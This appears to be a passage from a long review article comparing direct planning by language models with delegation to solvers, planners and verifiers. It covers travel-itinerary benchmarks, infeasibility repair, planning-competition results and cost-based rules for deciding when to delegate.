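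Hao and colleagues also tried four new problems, such as dividing tasks among robots and finding the shortest tour of ten cities. The prompt contained one travel example and a short description of the new problem. GPT-4o with Z3 found the best solution in 72% to 100% of cases, while GPT-4o without a solver found it in at most 4%. The descriptions were quite detailed, though, and the one for warehouse robots listed every distance to add up. GPT-4o still made mistakes. In a task about picking the highest-scoring blocks, it twice left out the requirement that the blocks be different, so Z3 picked the same high-scoring blocks more than once.

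An average TravelPlanner request took about four minutes and cost 74 cents. Z3 ran for only 38 seconds of that time, and GPT-4 spent most of the rest writing code. Across both sets of requests, 1.3% hit the 30-minute limit.

### Repairing impossible requests

All of those requests had a solution. To test impossible ones, Hao and colleagues wrote 39 requests for international Christmas trips and changed 12 TravelPlanner requests so that no plan could satisfy them. Some of the Christmas trips had up to four problems at once, such as a budget that was too low and no direct flight.

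When Z3 finds a request impossible, the language model receives the core, looks up more information and suggests a change. In one example, the core points to the first flight. The model finds that there are no flights from St. Petersburg to Rockford and suggests another destination. If the user agrees, the model changes the code and Z3 runs again. If the user refuses, the model has to suggest something else.

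The travellers were simulated. One agreed to everything, and the others each refused to give up one thing, such as their budget or their airline. Within ten rounds, the system found a workable trip in 78.6% of the Christmas cases and 85.0% of the TravelPlanner cases, averaged over the users. Without a solver, both figures were about 25%, but the comparison is somewhat unfair because the model without a solver had only one round of suggestions.

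A fairer comparison is with a version that kept Z3 but hid the core from the model. That version succeeded in 63.7% of the Christmas cases and 80% of the TravelPlanner cases, so the core helped, though less than the solver did. The core didn't help with users who refused to raise their budget. On the Christmas trips, the system satisfied 59.0% of these users with the core and 61.5% without it. A core that includes the budget may not be much use to the model, because it doesn't show which cut would save enough money. Extra solver queries, like the ones that produced the 20-dollar figure, might have helped.

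In these tests, any workable trip counted as a success, even if the user gave up more than necessary. Looking for the smallest change is a sensible remedy, but it isn't always the change the user would choose. *Multi-Objective Infeasibility Diagnosis for Routing Problems Using Large Language Models* (2025) criticizes most existing repair methods for making minimal changes and often overlooking what users prefer. Some travellers would rather pay 100 dollars more than miss the museum, so an application should offer them several options.

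Explaining a conflict is also useful in business, where the person who needs the answer often didn't write the formal model. In *OptiChat* (2025), a chatbot described infeasible optimization models and identified the conflict in under a minute, while experts with a similar tool for isolating it took 23 to 55 minutes.

### When not everything fits

Many travellers want to see more places than they have time for. If every place is a hard constraint, the solver can only report that the request is impossible. Picking the best places that fit would be more useful.

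*TRIP-PAL* (de la Rosa, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2024) uses a solver to do the search when planning one-day city visits. GPT-4 lists the attractions, rates each from 1 to 10 and estimates how long a visit takes. Ordinary code turns this information into a PDDL problem, so GPT-4 never writes PDDL. The planner Fast Downward then finds the day plan with the highest total rating. The possible actions, such as visiting an attraction or moving to the next one, are defined the same way for every city, and only the attractions, ratings and times change.

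De la Rosa and colleagues tested 100 problems in 20 cities, and each problem had ten attractions and eight hours to fill. GPT-4 received the same data as the planner, but only 14 of its plans were valid. It usually cut visits short, and one of its plans allowed 15 minutes for the Toronto Islands instead of three hours. Some of the other violations were minor, so the researchers also compared the ratings without checking the time limits. Even then, the planner's itinerary had the higher total rating in 79 of the 100 cases. GPT-4 tended to choose a few famous places, while the planner also fitted in smaller ones nearby.

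The planner's itineraries were the best possible only according to GPT-4's ratings and estimates. The ratings measured general popularity, and the travel times in the experiment were random numbers. If GPT-4 underestimates how long a museum visit takes, the planner will produce a schedule that is optimal by that estimate but impossible to follow.

### The benefit depends on the model

GPT-4 was so bad at planning that almost any solver would have improved its results. Newer models make the case for solvers less clear. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues first posted *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* in December 2025 and have since added newer models to the study.

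In their pipeline, the language model writes all the PDDL, including the list of actions that a person had to write for LLM+P. A planner tries to solve the problem and a validator looks for errors. The model then reads their output and chooses a specialized prompt, such as one for repairing syntax or checking time constraints. It can revise the PDDL up to four times before translating the plan into English.

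The table gives the percentage of correct plans without and with this pipeline. The first four tasks come from PlanBench, a benchmark of classical planning problems, and the other three from Natural Plan.

| Task | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3 → 90.0 | 99.2 → 99.0 |
| Logistics | 49.3 → 100 | 96.8 → 97.5 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3 → 100 | 97.0 → 97.3 |
| Logistics with disguised names | 7.3 → 100 | 97.5 → 97.3 |
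| Calendar scheduling | 82.9 → 85.3 | 93.0 → 93.0 |
| Meeting planning | 85.3 → 81.3 | 84.4 → 84.0 |
| Trip planning | 5.3 → 3.3 | 98.4 → 98.0 |

On PlanBench, the pipeline raised GPT-5.4's average from about 28% to 97.5%, but Gemini 3 Flash scored about 97% with or without it. Whether these problems appear to need a solver therefore depends on which model is tested.

The pipeline can make results worse. On a hard set of Sokoban puzzles, it lowered Gemini 3 Flash's success rate from 76% to 68% and that of the older Gemini 2.5 Flash from 78% to 20%. Gemini 2.5 Flash could evidently solve many puzzles that it couldn't describe properly in PDDL. But the pipeline raised the smaller GPT-5-mini's success rate from about 13% to 34%.

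Small differences in the table don't mean much, because another language model graded the plans by comparing them with reference answers. When it graded the same GPT-5.4 plans three times, the scores for one task varied by up to 12 points. That variation is larger than the drop in meeting planning, but too small to explain a jump from 7.3% to 100%.

The low trip-planning scores have a different cause. La Malfa and colleagues found that the reference answers count a travel day as a day in both cities, while OpenAI's models counted it only in the departure city. A solver can't correct this kind of misunderstanding, because it applies whatever rule the model writes.

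The pipeline guarantees less when the model also writes the planning rules. A person wrote the rules for LLM+P, so a plan from its planner at least followed rules that a person had approved. A model may write incorrect rules, such as ones that let trucks drive through walls, and a plan that follows them may be impossible to carry out.

### The work of building the formal model

Someone has to decide how to represent each kind of problem. Hao and colleagues admit that formulating a problem from scratch takes a lot of time, although users never see that work. Two systems from late 2026 are designed to reduce this time in different ways.

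In the first approach, a developer writes the formal model once, and the language model only fills in the details of each request. In *Replan, Repair, or Edit*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested such a system on 500 itineraries that had lost a flight, a hotel or an attraction. In 125 of them, the traveller insisted on a hotel that was no longer available, so no valid trip existed. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, the system handled 97.0% of all cases correctly and recognized all 125 impossible ones. With DeepSeek V4 Flash, it handled 84.6% correctly and recognized only 68% of the impossible ones. The solver and the formal model were the same, so the difference came from how well each language model extracted the details.

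A fixed formal model can handle only the kinds of constraint that its developer anticipated. *CRAFT* (Elmahallawy and Eldawy, 2026) gives the example of an electric car with 10% of its battery left, whose driver wants to stop at a park with a playground and then at a restaurant. Standard methods for routing with limited resources assume that a resource only runs down, so they can't represent a charging stop.

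Elmahallawy and Eldawy's system keeps one general search program for road networks and has the language model write four short functions for each request. They set up the starting conditions, update them along each road, compare two partial routes and recognize a finished one. The system answered up to 93% of the main test queries correctly, while the best competing system answered at most 42%. Elmahallawy and Eldawy wrote most of the queries themselves to cover many combinations of constraints, which probably made the test harder for a system with a fixed solver. Even so, the result suggests that developers don't need a separate program for every combination. The section "The view that help should be decided request by request" discusses how to choose among solvers.

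### Time limits

Solvers are fast on most of these problems, but their running time can rise suddenly. TRIP-PAL took hardly longer than GPT-4 alone with up to about ten attractions, but up to 800 seconds longer with 18 attractions in Rome. Ye and colleagues warn that Z3 can also become slow when a problem involves nonlinear arithmetic, such as multiplying two unknowns.

A solver is often slow because it has been asked for the best plan. In an LLM+P task where a robot mixes cocktails, a planner that had to prove its plan was the best solved 20% of the problems within 200 seconds, while a planner that could return any valid plan solved all of them. A traveller who wants a trip within budget may not need the cheapest one, so an application can return a valid plan when time runs out.

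### Requirements that are hard to state

A solver accounts only for what the formal problem includes. In the tests by Yuan and colleagues, the Z3 system changed about 6.6 parts of an itinerary after a single disruption and kept only about 65% of the original bookings. A repair program that changed only what it had to kept about 93%, with nearly the same success rate. Z3 could have kept more bookings too, but its instructions didn't include them. Similarly, *LLMAP* (2025) reports that an SMT solver modelled on the approach of Hao and colleagues tended to choose routes straight to the destination, skipping the stops along the way, because this broke no constraints.

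Developers can fix both problems by adding a constraint or a penalty, but this is harder when a traveller wants a relaxed day or a hotel with character. Pan and colleagues note that a system like theirs can handle only what its solvers' languages can express. A developer could define a relaxed day as one with at most three activities, but some travellers would find three exhausting and others would be bored.

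Translation uses some of what a model knows, though Kambhampati's group objects that using a model only for translation wastes most of it. Ye and colleagues found that their model inferred that "animals" in a word problem meant the chickens and cows together, and wrote the correct equation. A model that translates well could likewise add an hour for getting from the airport to the museum, even if the traveller didn't mention it. But if the model leaves it out, the solver may return a plan in which the flight lands at 13:55 and the museum visit starts at 14:00.

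## The view that strong models can plan without help

If the language model writes the plan itself, nobody has to build critics or a formal model, and no constraint can get lost when the problem is translated for a solver. Kambhampati's group rejected this option because models couldn't plan. Supporters of this view reply that the group tested GPT-4 and its contemporaries, and that models have improved so quickly since then that the old failure rates are a poor guide to how current models perform.

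Delegation can also slow planning and make results worse. GPT-4 with Z3 took minutes per TravelPlanner request, mostly to write the solver code, and translating a request can introduce new mistakes. The PDDL pipeline that La Malfa and colleagues built did not improve Gemini 3 Flash's results on PlanBench and worsened them on Sokoban. Direct planning sometimes works better than formalizing, as the section "Whether the formal problem matches the request" explains.

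### Competition problems without tools

The best evidence for this view comes from Corrêa and colleagues, who first posted their results in November 2025 and later added newer models. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks for each, 360 in all, so the models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The largest tasks involve stacking 477 blocks or delivering 470 lift passengers, and the longest plan a classical planner produced had 1,438 steps.

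Each model had one attempt per task and no tools. The prompt contained the PDDL files, a checklist of common mistakes and two solved examples from other domains. VAL then tested every plan. The researchers also ran each task a second time with random strings in place of all the names.

| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random names |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 |
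| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Best classical planner | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

GPT-3.5, from the family behind the original ChatGPT, solved none. Several of the newer models' valid plans had more than 500 steps. One illegal step invalidates a plan, so if a model's mistakes are independent, it must get each step right about 99.86% of the time to get a 500-step plan right half the time. These results are surprising given that GPT-4 failed at small block-stacking problems in 2023.

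Better models seem to account for more of the progress than better prompts do. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (Huang, Cohn and Lipovetzky, 2025), asking for step-by-step reasoning made plans more likely to run but only slightly more likely to be valid overall. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) compared six prompting methods on four models and found bigger differences between the models than between the prompts. The heavier methods used 5 to 22 times as many tokens as a plain request, with no clear gain.

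Not every recent model plans well, though. *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (2026) reports that the accuracy of Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash fell to 20% or lower when they planned directly on problems with 30 blocks. Gemini 3 Flash scored about 97% on PlanBench, so a high score on one set of problems does not guarantee a high score on larger ones.

### Random names

Replacing the names tests whether a model works from the rules or from familiar words. In ordinary Blocksworld, words such as "unstack" and "table" hint at what to do. If an action is called something like `xq7`, the model can rely only on the preconditions and effects.

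Kambhampati's group claimed that models mostly recall similar plans, based on tests that replace the names in a planning problem. Older models still fit that description fairly well. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, October 2026) tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, on 40 small Blocksworld problems. The model produced valid plans for 67.5% of them with ordinary names and 40.0% with every name replaced. In the study by Corrêa and colleagues, DeepSeek R1 solved 41% fewer tasks after the names were replaced, and GPT-5 solved 26% fewer.

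Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 6%. That is hard to explain if it mainly recalls familiar plans, since random strings contain very little it could recognize. It could have memorized general methods, such as clearing a tower from the top, and worked out from the rules where they apply. But doing so would be much closer to planning than what the critics described in 2023.

The smaller differences in the table should be read with caution. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 28 Blocksworld tasks with random names and only 21 with ordinary ones, and renaming can't have made the tasks easier. This may be chance, because the model attempted each task only once. It also used far more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks, which may explain the higher score. Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead of 11 tasks over the best planner is also too small to show which is better, and with random names the planner was ahead by three.

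### Which tasks models solve

The results differ widely between domains, which the totals don't show. The next table compares GPT-5 with LAMA, a well-known classical planner, on 45 tasks per domain. LAMA had up to 30 minutes per task.

| Domain | LAMA | GPT-5 | GPT-5, random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (stacking blocks) | 28 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (sandwiches for children, some with allergies) | 18 | 38 | 33 |
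| Floortile (robots painting floors) | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (lift passengers) | 45 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers (planetary exploration) | 34 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 21 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (collecting tools, tightening nuts) | 15 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 27 | 21 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's results are similarly uneven. It solved all 45 Spanner tasks but only 16 of the 45 Rovers tasks, fewer than half as many as LAMA solved.

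The Spanner planning problem shows how a language model can beat a planner. A worker walks one way along a path to tighten nuts at a gate, and each spanner on the path can tighten only one nut. A person quickly sees that the worker should pick up every spanner on the way. The planner LAMA guides its search with estimates that ignore what an action uses up. Those estimates treat one spanner as enough for all the nuts, so the search reaches a dead end only at the gate, when the worker can't go back for more. A model that finds the simple strategy can apply it to hundreds of spanners.

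In Rovers, several vehicles have to collect samples, take pictures and send back data, so the planner must decide which vehicle does what. A delivery company with 30 vans has a problem more like this than like Spanner. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (July 2025) also found that models struggled when a task placed heavy demands on coordinating resources. The best of its nine models, o1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 Thinking, each solved 63.4% of the problems overall.

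The two approaches also fail on different tasks. With hindsight, choosing the better of LAMA and GPT-5 for each domain would have solved 254 tasks, more than Gemini 3.1 Pro solved alone.

### Short plans as well as valid ones

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, however roundabout. Researchers at Google DeepMind asked whether Google's own Gemini 3 Pro also finds the shortest one. In Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, the model had to dig particular blocks out of towers and stack them. Moving a block takes two actions, so with *n* target blocks the shortest plan has

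2 × (number of blocks on top of the targets) + 2(*n* − 1)

steps. In one task, block 3 had seven blocks on top of it and had to go onto block 16, which had three. The shortest plan therefore had 20 + 2 = 22 steps.

In tests with increasing numbers of target blocks, LAMA stopped finding plans at about 25, and a planner that guarantees shortest plans solved none of the tasks. Gemini 3 Pro still found shortest plans for some tasks with more than 100 targets. When it succeeded, it consistently used about 47 reasoning tokens per step. Bohnet and colleagues take this as evidence that the model works through the towers one move at a time.

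This result is impressive, but the test favored the model in two ways. The planners had only 60 seconds, compared with LAMA's 30 minutes in the competition study. The researchers also built the tasks so that each tower could be cleared separately, which is why the formula above gives the answer immediately. A short program written for these tasks would solve all of them. Gemini 3 Pro found the shortcut by itself, which a general-purpose planner didn't, but this doesn't show that the model would outperform planners on tasks without a shortcut.

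The model's success was also less consistent than the abstract suggests by describing it as tracking the optimum with "near-perfect precision". The paper reports that Gemini 3 Pro solved about 58% of these tasks and only 21% optimally. With two target blocks in each tower, its success rate stayed about the same, but it found a shortest plan for only 10% of the tasks.

### What the competition results leave open

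Even Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 competition tasks, about a third. The tasks were also easier than real requests in one important way, because they were written in PDDL, which states every rule, while a traveller's message leaves the model to infer the preconditions. Recent models still fail many travel and shopping requests, as described in the section "How often unaided plans break hard constraints".

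Corrêa and colleagues also left out problems that involve numbers or durations, or that ask for the best plan. The trip from the first section has a budget and a museum visit at 14:00, so it falls outside what they tested. A model that can order a thousand lift stops may well be able to add up a hotel bill, but the study doesn't measure that.

The researchers needed an external verifier, VAL, to find out which plans were valid, and a user without one would have a harder time telling. When a classical planner runs out of time, it returns nothing, and the user knows to try something else. A model can fail silently by returning a neat 300-step plan in which step 212 is illegal, with nothing to warn the user. The study doesn't separate invalid plans from missing ones, so it is unclear how many of the 115 failures were silent.

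Other tests suggest that models rarely give up when they should. In Debnath and colleagues' tests, Qwen 2.5-72B never declined a problem, even when most of its plans were wrong. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested models on 50 tasks, ten of them impossible, which they described in English while keeping the PDDL hidden. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable tasks, but across the experiments the systems recognized impossible tasks less than 10% of the time. The four models included the fairly old Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, so the newest models may do better.

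In the same study, models also acted one step at a time, and an attempt ended at the first illegal action. Success rates then fell to at most 40%. A model could have matched its earlier score by reading the task, writing the whole plan and carrying it out, so the freedom to act can't have made the tasks harder. The models mostly acted without checking the current state.

The competition results are therefore a good argument against assuming that a model needs a solver, but a much weaker one against using a verifier. Once a problem is in PDDL, VAL can usually check a plan in under a second, and the check would reveal up to 115 failures that would otherwise go unnoticed. Skipping it makes sense mainly when nobody has written the rules down and writing them would be more trouble than dealing with a bad plan.

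### Two planning abilities

*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, July 2026) offers one reason why a model might write good plans and still fail to recognize impossible tasks. The study tested open models on 1,040 questions about planning problems. Some questions ask which actions are possible now, or what will be true after the next action. Others ask whether a fact can ever become true, or which facts must become true at some point in every successful plan. Holding the keys is such a fact in the locked-home example from the first section.

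They then tested whether one underlying ability could explain the pattern of right and wrong answers. Two abilities fitted better, with the chance of a correct answer given by

*p* = σ(θ₁ − *b*₁) × σ(θ₂ − *b*₂),

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the model's abilities, *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the question's difficulty for each, and σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Because the two parts are multiplied, strength in one can't make up for weakness in the other. If they are 95% and 10%, the model has a 9.5% chance.

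Huang and colleagues found that models became better at following individual actions, which they call "operational reasoning", as the models grew and reasoned for longer. The ability to survey what is reachable at all, which they call "structural enumeration", barely changed. The difference matters for impossible requests, because recognizing one requires knowing that no sequence of actions reaches the goal.

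In one experiment, Qwen3.5-27B reasoned step by step about which facts can become true and answered 56.9% of the questions correctly. Its score rose to 70.0% when the prompt included a complete list of reachable facts. When the model had to write a program to produce the list, its score fell to 35.4%, mostly because the program described the problem wrongly or listed the possibilities incorrectly. Whenever a program did produce the right list, the model answered correctly. So code helps only if the model can first describe the problem, which is also the weak point of delegating to a solver.

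The largest models in this study had 27 billion parameters, and none was a leading commercial system. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the flat trend might not continue at larger sizes, so their result is not a reason to dismiss Gemini 3.1 Pro's 245 solved tasks.

### Newer models

Models released since then have kept improving, at least on visual puzzles. *MindTopo* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) showed models pictures of puzzles and let them choose one move at a time. The puzzles included connecting pipes, untangling ropes and trapping a moving cat. GPT-5.5 solved 8.0%, GPT-5.6-Sol 19.8% and GPT-6 Astra 49.8%. On a puzzle that requires drawing one line through a grid to separate the colours, the three models' rates were 0%, 9.3% and 70.7%.

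A model can fail these puzzles by misreading the picture, so the scores don't carry over to PDDL or travel requests. They do show how quickly a failure rate can go out of date. But GPT-6 Astra still failed half the time, while people scored between 83% and 100% on the tasks in an earlier release of the benchmark.

### What direct planning costs

Corrêa and colleagues ran LAMA on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory. They cite an estimate that DeepSeek R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics memory and conclude that language models are orders of magnitude less efficient than planners. But a server shares that memory among many users, so one plan costs little. GPT-5's tests cost about 100 dollars, or 14 cents per attempt over the 720 ordinary and renamed tasks and 28 cents per valid plan.

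A cost of 28 cents is negligible for someone planning a holiday, but it matters more to a warehouse that replans every minute. The cost also rises with the length of the plan. At 47 tokens per step, the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi from the first section would take about 49 million tokens.

But a planner can't read a request written in ordinary language, such as an email, so someone has to pay for a language model either way. The useful comparison is between the cost of having the model write a plan and the cost of having it write a formal problem. For a weekend trip, the plan may well be shorter.

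The case for using a model as the planner weakens when many similar requests arrive. In June 2026 Jendrik Seipp, who co-wrote the competition study, gave a talk at ICAPS's *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs*. He writes in his abstract that the latest models beat the strongest planners in several domains, but that using a model as the planner is "still rarely the best choice". He prefers to have the model write parts of a planner, which is faster and cheaper and uses far less energy. *Planning in the LLM Era* describes a similar shift towards models that write a solver once for a whole family of problems.

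A model could, for instance, write the planner's heuristic. The planner would still check every action against the rules, so a bad heuristic could slow the search but couldn't put an illegal step into the plan.

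## The view that help should be decided request by request

The evidence so far doesn't favour one policy for every request. Translating problems into PDDL for a planner helped GPT-5.4 far more than Gemini 3 Flash, and GPT-5 beat LAMA in some domains but lost in others. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (2025) found that solvers helped on constraint problems that require repeated backtracking, while step-by-step reasoning did better on problems with short chains of deduction or unstated assumptions.

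The consequences of a mistake also vary. A bad plan for a free Saturday does little harm, but a mistake in an itinerary with nonrefundable tickets can cost hundreds of dollars. On this view, a system should therefore decide for each request whether to get help and what kind.

### When help is worth its cost

Let *p*₀ be the chance that the model's own plan is correct and *p*₁ the chance with help. Let *L* be the loss from a wrong plan and *c* the extra cost of the help, including any waiting time. The expected cost is (1 − *p*₀)*L* without help and (1 − *p*₁)*L* + *c* with it, so delegation pays when

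(*p*₁ − *p*₀) × *L* > *c*.

Suppose help raises the chance of a correct plan from 0.90 to 0.97 and costs 5 cents per request. Over 100 requests, it prevents seven wrong plans for 5 dollars, or about 71 cents each. Delegation is worthwhile if a wrong plan costs more than that. Almost any booking error does, so the price of computing rarely determines whether to delegate a traveller's request. It matters more for frequent, low-stakes decisions, such as which shelf a warehouse robot should visit next.

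The gain in accuracy usually matters more, because it can be zero or negative. The figure of 0.97 assumes that the model nearly always describes the problem correctly to the solver. If formalizing succeeds only 85% of the time, and the solver returns a correct plan in those cases and a wrong one in the rest, then *p*₁ is 0.85, which is lower than the model's own 0.90. Using the solver is then the worse choice however serious errors are, and its disadvantage grows as they become more serious, so a developer who adds a solver out of caution could make a high-stakes application worse.

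The system would do better if it could detect some of the failures. If three quarters of the 15 failures per 100 requests produced no plan instead of a wrong one, as happened with GPT-4 and Z3 on TravelPlanner, the system could fall back on the model's own plan for those requests. About ten more requests would then get correct plans, for a total of about 95. That estimate is optimistic, because a request that is hard to formalize is probably also hard to plan for.

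Testing the finished plan may be worth the cost even if the model translates only 85% of requests correctly. Suppose each translation error drops a constraint. A solver may then return a plan that breaks the missing constraint, whereas a verifier may miss a violation but won't reject a good plan. If 90 out of 100 plans are good, all 90 pass, and the verifier catches eight or nine of the ten bad ones if the errors are independent. The system can then try again on the plans it rejected or report that it has no plan. At one cent per test, testing is worth the cost if a wrong plan costs at least 12 cents more than no plan.

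Other translation errors make the verifier too strict. If the model turns a 400-dollar limit into 300 dollars, the verifier will reject good plans. If all the errors were like that, the verifier would reject 13 or 14 good plans out of 100, and testing could easily do more harm than good. Developers can avoid much of this risk by writing the tests themselves and having the model fill in only the numbers.

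### The reject option and learning to defer

This trade-off is much older than language models. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) traces research on it to 1970, when Chow studied classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories) that could decline to answer. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and *c* for declining, Chow's rule is to decline when the most likely answer has a probability of 1 − *c* or less. With *c* = 0.2, the classifier answers only if it is more than 80% sure. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability doesn't matter, since the decision is the same at 88% as at 96%.

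Chow's rule matches the delegation rule if help always produces a correct plan. Then *p*₁ = 1, and the model should delegate when *p*₀ < 1 − *c*/*L*. If help costs 5 cents and a wrong plan costs a dollar, the model should plan alone only when it has at least a 95% chance of being right. If a wrong plan costs 100 dollars, the threshold is 99.95%.

Both costs can differ between requests. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes a version of Chow's rule in which each input has its own cost of declining, and *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) gives each case its own cost of error. The probabilities are harder to estimate. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work showing that Chow's rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off.

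Real help isn't always right, and research on learning to defer takes this into account. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), the system learns to choose between a classifier and an expert, either of which can make mistakes. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) explains that if all mistakes are equally serious and consulting the expert is free, the best policy is to defer whenever the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) adds a consultation fee and arrives at the rule above, which is to ask when the expected reduction in loss exceeds the fee.

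In planning, the "expert" is the whole process of formalizing the problem and solving it, so low confidence in the model's own plan isn't enough reason to delegate. If a request is so vague that the model would also describe it wrongly to a solver, asking the user a question will help more.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that when a model carries out a long task with tools, the system needs to know whether stepping in now would change the outcome, as well as how likely the task is to fail. They also show that accurate confidence in each step doesn't guarantee accurate confidence in the whole task, because errors in different steps are related. Per-step confidence is therefore not enough for the delegation rule, which needs a probability for the whole plan.

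### Fast and slow solvers

SOFAI, short for "slow and fast AI", is a design that applies this kind of rule. Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI*, based it on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between quick, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. In SOFAI, "solver" means any program that proposes a solution, including one that guarantees nothing. The system works like this:

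1. A fast solver proposes a solution based on past experience and reports its confidence.
2. A metacognitive module, which decides whether to accept the proposal, makes a quick check. It accepts if the confidence is high enough for the reward at stake, or if there isn't enough time or memory to do more.
3. Otherwise, the module uses records of past problems to estimate how much better the slow solver would do and what running it would cost.
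4. If the expected gain exceeds the cost, the slow solver runs. If not, the system uses the fast solver's proposal.

The last two steps apply the delegation rule, using estimates from experience. The quick check is less suitable for hard constraints, because a system short of time accepts a plan even if its confidence is low, and a traveller would often be better off with no plan than with such a plan.

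Fabiano, Horesh and colleagues (2023), in *Fast and Slow Planning*, tested the design on 700 Blocksworld problems. The fast solver combined a lookup of similar past problems with Plansformer, a language model trained to write plans, and the slow solver was Fast Downward. With a limit of 60 seconds per problem, the combined system solved 671 and Fast Downward alone solved 586, though the combined system took longer on average (18.5 seconds compared with 12.3). But a problem counted as solved if the plan reached half of its goals. Users can set the combined system to accept only complete plans, but the experiment didn't use that setting, so it doesn't show which system solved more problems completely.

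A version called SOFAI-LM uses language models as both the fast and the slow solver. Khandelwal, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Coupled with Metacognition Can Outperform Reasoning Models*, used the 8-billion-parameter IBM Granite 3.3 with its reasoning mode off as the fast solver and an 8-billion-parameter version of the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 as the slow one. An exact test replaces the confidence score. In graph colouring, where connected points need different colours, a program looks for connected points with the same colour. In debugging, it runs the repaired code on test cases. The fast model gets feedback and up to 15 attempts, and the slow model takes over if these attempts fail or stop improving.

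| Task | DeepSeek R1 alone | SOFAI-LM |
|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring, 25 points | 2% | 42% |
| Debugging, Python | 37% | 70% |
| Debugging, C++ | 40% | 73% |

SOFAI-LM also took less time on all three tasks. When the slow model took over, giving it the failed attempts improved its debugging but worsened its graph colouring. Khandelwal and colleagues suggest that a bug needs only a local repair, while a bad colouring may have to be redone from scratch.

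The slow model solves 2% of the graph-colouring problems alone, so it probably didn't contribute much to the 42%. Most of the gain must have come from testing and retrying, as in the verifier loop that Kambhampati's group proposed. An ordinary constraint solver would also colour most 25-point graphs almost instantly. The result is therefore better evidence for testing plans than for choosing well between two planners.

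Testing first makes the choice much easier, though. Before the test, *p*₀ is only an estimate. If a sound verifier knows all the constraints, the test shows with certainty whether the plan is correct. Suppose that a test costs 1 cent and a solver 5 cents, that the model plans correctly 90% of the time, and that formalizing works 85% of the time. A system that tests every plan and sends only the failures to the solver spends an average of 1.5 cents per request and gets 98.5% right, if formalizing works as well on those harder requests as on the rest. With these numbers, the solver is useful as a fallback but would lower accuracy if it handled every request.

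### Choosing among solvers

A system that delegates may also have to choose a solver. Logic-LM had several, but its developers chose one in advance for each set of problems. In *Adaptive LLM-Symbolic Reasoning via Dynamic Logical Solver Composition*, Xu, Beckmann and colleagues (2025) had a language model choose. The model splits the input into separate questions and labels each as one of four types. A router then picks the matching solver, such as Z3 for SMT problems or MiniZinc for constraint satisfaction. The model writes the formal problem in that solver's language and translates the answer back.

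Xu and colleagues tested this on a mixture of five sets of problems, ranging from logic puzzles to matching patients with clinical trials. GPT-4o chose the expected solver 98.0% of the time, and the system answered 92.1% of the questions correctly. Without solvers, GPT-4o scored 65.1%, or 75.1% if the prompt included the type of problem. With randomly chosen solvers, the system scored 29.0%, but this comparison is weak because solvers often can't process problems of the wrong type.

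The router had to choose one of the four solvers, even when the model would have done better alone. On the problems in first-order logic, GPT-4o scored 76.0% alone when it knew the type of problem and 69.1% with the solver. The difference was much larger for Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model. It chose the right solver 97.7% of the time, almost as often as GPT-4o, but often wrote formal problems that the solver couldn't read. With solvers it answered 12.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 60.8% when it reasoned step by step without them.

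*COOPA* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a system for business problems such as scheduling and resource allocation, forbids the model that chooses the solver from solving anything itself. The prompt requires this model, called the dispatcher, to pass the complete problem to one of four specialized agents in its first step, without doing any calculations. The agents must run real code before they report a result. These rules are meant to stop a model from inventing numbers that look like a solver's output, but they also mean that the system never checks whether the model could have answered directly.

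Before the dispatcher gets the problem, another part of the system drafts the formal version three times. It scores the parameters, variables, objective and constraints of each draft and keeps the one whose lowest score is highest. In one example, five workers with different speeds had to staff five stations on an assembly line. The first draft maximized the sum of their speeds, although the slowest station determines how fast the line runs. The model gave that objective 30 out of 100 and corrected it in the next draft.

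COOPA solved 64.8% of the problems on average across eight language models, and the best competing system solved 61.6%. But 91.1% of the calls went to the same agent, so the difference doesn't show that choosing among solvers helped. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and credit most of the gain to the repeated drafting.

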